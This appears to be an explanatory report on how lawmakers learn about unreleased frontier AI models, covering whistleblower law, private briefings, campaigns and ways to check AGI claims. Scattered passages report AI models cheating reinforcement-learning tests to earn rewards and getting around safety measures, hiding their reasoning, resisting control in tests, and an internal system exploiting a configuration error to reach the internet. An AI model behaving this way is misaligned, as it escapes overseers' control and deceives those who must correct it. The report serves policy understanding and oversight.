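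On 17 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, questioned four witnesses in public. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified that a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. Helen Toner, another witness, had been on the board that fired Altman, so she was supposedly one of the people the Q* letter was addressed to.

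Saunders was forecasting, and he did not claim that OpenAI had AGI. His evidence was largely public. He pointed to o1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, and said that it had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to performing at gold-medal level. His three years run out in September 2027, so the forecast was still open in December 2026. His firsthand account of OpenAI's security was less dramatic but more useful to a committee, because senators could have questioned the company about it the next day and asked for records. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

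Congress passed no AI safety law in response. But Grassley had argued during the summer that employees must be able to tell Congress about AI's risks, and eight months after the hearing he introduced a bill to protect employees who do.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills had at least two dozen sources, compared with two for the Q* story, but she attributes some of her information to people outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers therefore can't tell how many sources were employees, how many worked at each company, or how many had used the models they feared. She writes that "many" employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest models, but gives no figure.

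Their main concern was control, because of how companies train models. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. The more capable a model becomes, the better it gets at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, but the newest models show less of it. One researcher told Mills that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The insiders warned about systems that already resisted control in tests and superhuman ones that might come later, but they did not claim that either company had AGI.

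Mills did not publish a test result or name the models concerned, but much was already public. OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

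Staff had also said similar things under their own names. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and said that executives expressed fear in private that they toned down for the press. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. This public support made Mills's anonymous sources considerably more credible than the two behind the Q* letter, at least on the claim that many insiders were worried.

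The companies' replies supported the report more than they undermined it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers the models it uses itself as well as those it releases. The spokesperson added that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson denied that the companies had stronger models or that staff were afraid of them. But a company benefits from a reputation for having models too powerful to sell, so its failure to deny the claim is weaker evidence than an admission against its interest.

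Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees. He called the issue "just as important as the news from Nvidia yesterday", referring to the scandal over its chips and China. IBTimes UK reported that he urged Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority. Schatz, who had led the letter to OpenAI two years earlier, objected to waiting for the new year because he thought the risks were imminent and the alarm nearly universal.

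The Democrats would not have subpoena power until 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members say they plan. The newest entries, from late November and 1 December, include inquiries into Nvidia's chip sales and the Department of Homeland Security's contractors. Casar also appears, as the first signatory of a letter from 37 House Democrats about Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI. That inquiry had named executives and a specific decision to investigate. The Axios report named no witness for Casar to call, and any employee who volunteered would have to consider how far the law would protect them.

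### Why a true warning may have no protection

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that a person cannot legally be punished for making. The United States has no general law protecting private employees who make such reports. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing someone who talks to a reporter. Congress has instead passed protections for particular industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and most of them protect a worker who reports a violation of that industry's rules. Few federal rules cover AI, so an engineer who reveals that a company has built a dangerous model may be describing something legal.

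Some of these laws might still help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, including to members of Congress. Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026. If its executives told investors that no internal model was close to AGI, the act would plausibly protect an engineer who knew otherwise and reported the fraud to a senator. If the executives had said nothing misleading, the act probably wouldn't cover a report that the model was dangerous. Another finance law, the Dodd-Frank Act, also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation.

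Companies that sell to the government face stricter rules. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and again allows them to tell a member of Congress. Several frontier developers have held federal contracts. It is uncertain whether a court would protect warnings about a model unrelated to the contract. The civilian version of the law also excludes work for the intelligence agencies.

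### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, including Schatz. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, both from California, introduced a companion bill. The bill covers contractors and current and former employees. Its most important feature is its definition of a violation, which includes breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that the development, deployment or use of AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Because the definition includes development, an insider could report a model that the company never intends to release. Security flaws that might let someone steal the technology, of the kind Saunders described to the Senate, would also count.

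The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, a supervisor, or any member or committee of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal court. An employee who won could get their job back and double the lost pay. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration, which would address agreements like OpenAI's.

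The bill does not protect people who go to the press, so Mills's sources would gain protection if they spoke to Casar but not if they spoke to her. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, and courts applying that law have considered how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen. If judges read the AI bill the same way, an engineer who reported that a model had repeatedly escaped its test environment would have a strong case, and one who believed that AGI might arrive in three years would have a weaker one. An employee who revealed only that a company was hiding AGI might have no case, because the bill protects warnings about danger, and secrecy is not a danger in itself.

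Grassley's bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he does not control the bill's progress. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will then have to reintroduce it.

### California and other jurisdictions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a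 single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. These employees may also report violations of the act itself, including a company's failure to meet its reporting duties.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

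SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who came across alarming behaviour while building a product would probably fall outside it, as would a contractor or former employee. Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but the law does not name legislators. A member of Congress might count as a "federal authority", but until a court says so, it would be safer for an employee to go to the attorney general first. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony at a legislative hearing, but only about suspected violations of law.

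The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. Under the directive, a breach includes conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. The directive also protects people who go straight to the public when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. An engineer in California who used the channel also could not count on EU law to protect their job.

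British and Australian law come closer to covering a warning to a lawmaker. The UK protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law has been broken, and they can make protected disclosures to members of the House of Commons on matters that a regulator covers. A Google DeepMind researcher in London may therefore have better protection for telling an MP about a dangerous model than a colleague in California has for telling a senator. No British regulator has specific responsibility for frontier models, though, so the researcher would have to fit the danger under a matter that an existing regulator covers. Australian company law allows an emergency disclosure to a member of parliament or a journalist about a substantial and imminent danger to health or safety, if the person has already told a regulator and gives it written notice.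 Canada offers much less protection. Its criminal code protects employees who report offences to law enforcers, but would not protect those who warn about a dangerous model that breaks no law.

### Trade secrets and classified information

An insider who is protected from being fired may still be sued. The details that would make a warning convincing, such as test scores, training methods and the behaviour of an unreleased model, are often trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. This leaves the same gap as employment law. An engineer who gave a senator evidence of fraud would have immunity under trade-secret law, but would have no such assurance if the file described a dangerous but legal model.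 The immunity never covers publishing the file.

The act also does not protect employees from breach-of-contract claims, because its immunity covers only trade-secret claims. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would hide a serious public danger, but an employee would learn whether a court will do so only after being sued. Grassley's bill would override contracts that waive its protections, though it does not amend trade-secret law. Insiders can reduce the risk by describing the danger without handing over documents. They can also ask a committee to subpoena them, because a private agreement does not excuse a witness from testifying under subpoena.

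Classified information is a more serious obstacle, since revealing it to the wrong person can be a crime. A company's secret research is not automatically classified, but it may become so if the company works with the military or an intelligence agency, or if a model produces information the government already protects, such as methods for breaking codes. Employees on classified projects hold security clearances and sign lifelong secrecy agreements.

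The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a limited way to warn Congress. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. An urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity, such as an abuse or a serious failure in running one. An agency's own use of a hidden model could qualify, but a company's private AGI probably would not, even if the agency knew a lot about it. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The House Intelligence Committee received it only after issuing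 a subpoena.

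## Private briefings and demonstrations for lawmakers

Lawmakers can learn about an unreleased model from private briefings as well as from whistleblowers. Companies, outside experts and government officials brief them and their staff, and campaigners do the same in several countries. Attendees can usually describe a closed-door session afterwards, unless it is classified.

### What the companies showed

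Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software security flaws. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The staff heard what the new models could mean for the security of critical infrastructure, and discussed a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

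Companies do tell Congress about models that the public can't use, but the public already knew that Mythos Preview existed. Either company could have hidden a stronger model by leaving it out, and the staff had no independent list to check against.

Members reacted more strongly to a different briefing that month, on jailbroken models, which have been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had seen after briefly typing in questions was "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf". The demonstration frightened members because they could watch the danger for themselves. But it used tools that were already easy to get, so members could not have learned anything from it about a model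 that a company was keeping secret.

On 13 May, 35 House members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), says that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. The members asked for a federal plan to handle such discoveries and a process for spotting sudden jumps in what AI can do, including in AI research. The process was to include "a mechanism for timely congressional briefings" when a new ability affected national security. They gave Cairncross 30 days to brief their staff and 45 to reply in writing.

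The letter came three weeks after the April briefings, but there is little evidence that the briefings caused it. Its footnotes cite Anthropic's posts, news reports and government documents, all of which were public, though some signatories may have heard more in private. Pfluger, Ogles and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, did not sign it. Garbarino gave his own account of a Mythos Preview demonstration in June, a month after the letter.

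### What outside experts told Congress

The Senate had already held private sessions on a larger scale. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with people from industry, civil rights groups, trade unions and universities. For the forum on "doomsday scenarios", Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI, submitted a paper dated a week after the first press report on Q*.

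In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told senators that developers would probably soon be able to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and that human extinction was the most likely result unless the problem of controlling them was solved. He did not claim that anyone had built such a system, and he wrote that the AI of the time posed no existential threat. He asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. Until that existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in an emergency.

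President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of their tests, but it was unclear whether they had to run any. Bourgon pointed out in a footnote to the statement that requiring only reports would discourage testing. A company that never tests a hidden model for its most alarming abilities has nothing to disclose, and it can truthfully tell a lawmaker that no test has found them.

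Schumer and three other senators later published a policy roadmap for committees to consider. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two advocates who had objected to the format in 2023, argue that the forums were a mistake. They complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, that the press and the public could not assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. The roadmap emphasised funding and contained little about guardrails. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed.

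Their complaint about the record is justified, although Schumer's website has written statements such as Bourgon's. The claim that the secrecy contributed to the bills' failure is less convincing. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and the public Senate hearing in September 2024, where former OpenAI staff testified, did not produce an AI safety law either.

Members of the House were more candid in an informal roundtable held by an Oversight subcommittee on 16 April 2026, nine days after the Mythos announcement. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. According to the Office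 of Representative Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), many members worried about Mythos. They also raised AI pornography, the climate, federal workers' use of chatbots and ways to attract AI firms to their districts. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. The format let members admit how worried they were, but they covered so many subjects that nobody pursued the question of what Anthropic had built.

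Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a more focused session on 16 September. He invited all senators to hear Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders's invitation referred to the warning Jacob Coxon posted when he resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was not among the announced speakers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) noted that the session would last an hour and that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

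Of the three, Cotra was best placed to say what a company's unreleased models had done, because she had studied an incident involving them. Hinton and Tegmark could explain why such models might be dangerous, but they had no inside knowledge of the latest ones. Because the companies were left out, senators heard no sales pitch, but they also had no one in the room to ask directly what the companies were holding back.

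Private briefings produce no official transcript, and it is unclear how many senators came to this one. Three days later, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Tegmark was an advocate who had just addressed the senators, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

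A week after the session, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The briefing did not lead to the bill, because Sanders had already announced the ban on 15 September, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A better measure of the session's effect is whether it helped senators who did not already agree with him find common ground. By 29 September the bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election.

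### What the executive branch withheld

Officials can know things about unreleased models that outside experts don't, but in 2026 they told Congress less than many senators wanted. In early August the administration announced that it had finished a framework for testing frontier models before release, but it did not reveal what the framework said. Senators were still asking what was in it. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the framework was supposed to check, had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July.

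That month, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked how the administration decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and under what legal authority (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wanted an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary", which would let officials protect technical secrets without making the policy itself secret.

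Schumer, now the minority leader, went further on 14 September and demanded a classified briefing for the whole Senate. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists the subjects as the testing of frontier models, the export of advanced chips to China, and the defence of hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled cyberattacks. He did not name a date or any officials. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

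There is no public sign that the briefing had taken place by early December. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that, three weeks after Schumer's demand, the framework was still secret and Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers. The demand may have failed because Schumer, as minority leader, could not compel anyone to come, but a briefing can also fall through because a chairman cancels it.

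After the November elections, Republican senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, postponed a classified briefing on AI that his staff had arranged for committee members. Brugger obtained an email listing the topics and reported on it in *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*. The topics included Mythos, "federal government awareness of non-public loss-of-control events", and new powers that Congress might grant. The email gave the Hugging Face incident as its example of such an event. That incident was public by then, so the senators may have wanted to know what the government had learned before the companies disclosed it, or whether there had been other incidents, but the email did not specify.

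Cairncross, who had received the House letter in May, was due to speak, as was Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official under scrutiny for his dealings with Nvidia. Cruz's office did not respond to Brugger's request for comment. Of the publicly known sessions planned in 2026, this one came closest to addressing what the government knew about events inside AI companies that the public had not heard about.

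Even when a classified briefing goes ahead, it may not settle much. In September, senators on the Armed Services Committee heard from a senior Pentagon official about defence strategy. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* reports that Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, described it as "just sort of dodge and punt", while Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said it had answered all his questions. Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, would not discuss it. After a classified briefing on a hidden AI model, voters would likewise hear conflicting verdicts from the senators who attended, with no way to tell who was right.

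### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, warns lawmakers about where AI is heading but does not claim to know of a hidden system. Its work is useful here because it has briefed legislators in several countries and published figures on those briefings, though nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it.

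The campaign began in Britain in December 2024, with about three staff working on Parliament and no existing contacts there. They wrote to lawmakers to offer private briefings, asked them to sign a public statement, and then encouraged signatories to speak or act in Parliament. Two staff usually led each meeting. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that just over a third of the lawmakers she met sat in the House of Commons and a similar share in the House of Lords. The rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She had briefed twice as many lawmakers by the time of a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

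ControlAI attributes its success mainly to bluntness. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes that the group describes the stakes "without mincing words" and that lawmakers who had never heard of the risks often leave a meeting as supporters. ControlAI says its staff also revise their pitch after each meeting and use every signature to win the next. When they approached politicians in Canada, Germany and the United States, they could open by saying that dozens of British lawmakers from different parties had already signed. García Martínez calls the aim "common knowledge". A politician who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, so it helps to know that colleagues are worried too.

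Miotti reported that more than 110 UK lawmakers had signed by early 2026. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the total at 125 by 5 May, from more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly one MP in 14 had signed. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

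The assessment also says that about 48.5% of lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would yield fewer than 80 signatures, so a third or more of the signatories probably signed without a meeting or before one. It attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. About half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters did not sign, even after agreeing to hear the case in private.

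The statement is milder than some descriptions of it. Its signatories agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask the UK to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. On extinction, they only acknowledge that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk a global priority. The statement does not say whether anyone is close to building superintelligent AI, so a signature does not show how a lawmaker would respond to a claim that a company had already built it.

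Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, and other MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, and the report would have to consider superintelligence. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. The House of Commons had not considered it by May.

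The government's response was much weaker. ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, but by May ministers had still not introduced the binding regulation that the statement asks for. One possible reason, based on lgonza's assessment, is that ministers met far more often with the AI industry and its supporters. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, they recorded at least 530 meetings on AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations, against about one with ControlAI. The assessment includes the caveat that the comparison isn't like for like, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members rather than ministers. But ministers largely decide which bills Parliament has time to pass, so a campaign can persuade many MPs without getting a law.

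In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where he, Bourgon, Tegmark and others testified. The hearings are more useful than a signature because the witnesses spoke on the record and anyone can quote them. But Parliament might have held them without ControlAI, and Miotti does not report any resulting Canadian law.

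The witnesses also overlap with those in Washington. Bourgon had submitted evidence to the Senate in 2023, and Tegmark later addressed Sanders's session. When a lawmaker hears that experts have convinced legislators in three countries, some of those experts may be the same people.

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. In roughly the first nine months, according to lgonza, it briefed 18 members of Congress in person and staff at more than 90 offices. Congress has 535 voting members, so the in-person briefings reached only a small share of them. Staff draft bills and decide what their boss reads, but a briefing for an aide may never reach the member. Others had used the tactic earlier. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 such meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023.

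### Whether briefings change votes or bills

Most of the evidence that briefings work comes from the people who give them. A fair test would compare lawmakers who had a briefing with similar ones who did not. ControlAI's figures cannot provide that comparison, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. It is unclear how many of the signatures changed a vote.

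lgonza's assessment instead compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and finds that few recruited parliamentarians as quickly. Speed may matter less than pressure from outside Parliament. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, won the support of 412 MPs, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. That campaign had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Zero Hour, a later climate campaign, gathered the support of 246 parliamentarians over about five and a half years for a bill that has not become law.

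Private conversations can also reduce concern. According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began its campaign. In 2023 he said that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him. A year later he told Politico, for *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that he was not convinced Congress needed to crack down, and that fear did not justify a law unless someone could name the harm the law would prevent. Politico also reported that Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous.

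Both men signed the letter about Mythos in May 2026. By then Anthropic had published the kind of evidence Lieu had asked for, a specific model and a count of the flaws the model had found. Politico does not establish that lobbying caused either man's earlier scepticism, and other events may have changed their minds since. A signature is also weak evidence that a lawmaker will support legislation, since Lieu signed a statement about extinction and still saw no need for a law a year later.

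A demonstration is the quickest way to make a danger specific, but the presenter chooses what to show. A company can select the task that makes its model look most impressive, or most manageable, and leave out the failed attempts. A campaigner can pick the most frightening example. Lawmakers have little chance to check for themselves. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. A senator who watches a company demonstrate an advanced agent may never have used the ordinary version, and so have nothing to compare it with.

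Lawmakers can reduce the presenter's control over a demonstration by choosing some of the tasks themselves and bringing their own technical adviser. They could also ask to see the same task on a model already on sale. If that model did nearly as well, the demonstration would be poor evidence of a secret breakthrough.

Lawmakers may also be unable to use what they learn. After a classified session, a senator who wants to persuade colleagues or voters has to find the same facts in public sources, and there may be none if the model is truly secret. By default, the law doesn't stop lawmakers from repeating what they hear in a private meeting with a company or campaigner, but they may have promised confidentiality to get the meeting, or may have nothing to quote except their own recollection. Hickok and Rotenberg think the Senate should hold its sessions in public, and point out that even the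 commission on the 11 September attacks held open hearings. Some details should stay private, such as instructions for exploiting an unfixed software flaw, but a company or agency can protect those and still state publicly that a model exists, what kind of dangerous work it can do and who has tested it.

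## How a claim about an unreleased model can be checked

To check a claim that a company has AGI, a lawmaker has to know which abilities would count and who can test the model for those abilities. People disagree about what counts even when a model is publicly available. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but it remains the best test case because outsiders could try it and several published a verdict.

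### One model, three standards

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's leaders did not quite claim that Astra met this definition. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide about Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

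The most direct evidence would have been a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left it out. Even a high score would be open to dispute, because somebody has to decide which work counts. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" involves a value judgement. The charter's definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so a sceptic could object that a system without a body can't do nursing or plumbing.

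Kokotajlo's standard is much harder to meet, since it requires a model to be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. One clear failure would refute a claim that a model meets this standard, and no finite set of tests could prove it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That was a prediction, not a test result, but OpenAI had not shown that Astra matched the best people at everything.

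ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. Astra's two scores from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

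With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap between them. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

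Both harnesses are defensible. A person playing a game remembers their own reasoning, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra did not. ARC Prize also holds that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and set goals.

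Astra did reach one of ARC Prize's markers of human ability. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among players who finished the level, out of about 500 members of the public. Being more efficient than a typical successful player is impressive, but Kokotajlo's definition requires a comparison with the best human players, which this result doesn't provide.

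Astra is arguably AGI under OpenAI's charter, not proven to be AGI by ARC Prize's standard, and almost certainly not AGI by Kokotajlo's. A lawmaker can avoid much of this dispute by asking about specific abilities, such as whether a model can finish a week of a research engineer's work without help.

A benchmark score also depends on the harness used to run the model. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that in one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.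 If a company quotes a score for a model that nobody else can run, a lawmaker should ask which harness produced it and how the company's older models scored with the same one.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under their contract if OpenAI achieved AGI, so both companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the clause's wording changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a popular and fairly narrow product might pass this test, and a brilliant system used only for research might fail it.

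In October 2025 the companies replaced this approach with an independent expert panel that would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed such a declaration, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue and would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). Those rights covered models meant only for internal use, so for a time one outside company had a contractual interest in models that the public could not see. In their announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or explain what test they would apply.

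The panel could start work only if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so it would not have helped with a secret AGI. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, and the panel protected Microsoft against a premature claim. A legislature also has to worry about concealment, so it would need a panel that it could convene itself.

The arrangement did not last. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process were unchanged, but in April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, which OpenAI described as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not made a declaration for the panel to judge.

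### What a checker needs

Someone checking a claim about an unreleased model needs access to that model. In most outside testing, the company chooses which model to hand over and on what terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access was fairly generous, but it covered only the model OpenAI had chosen.

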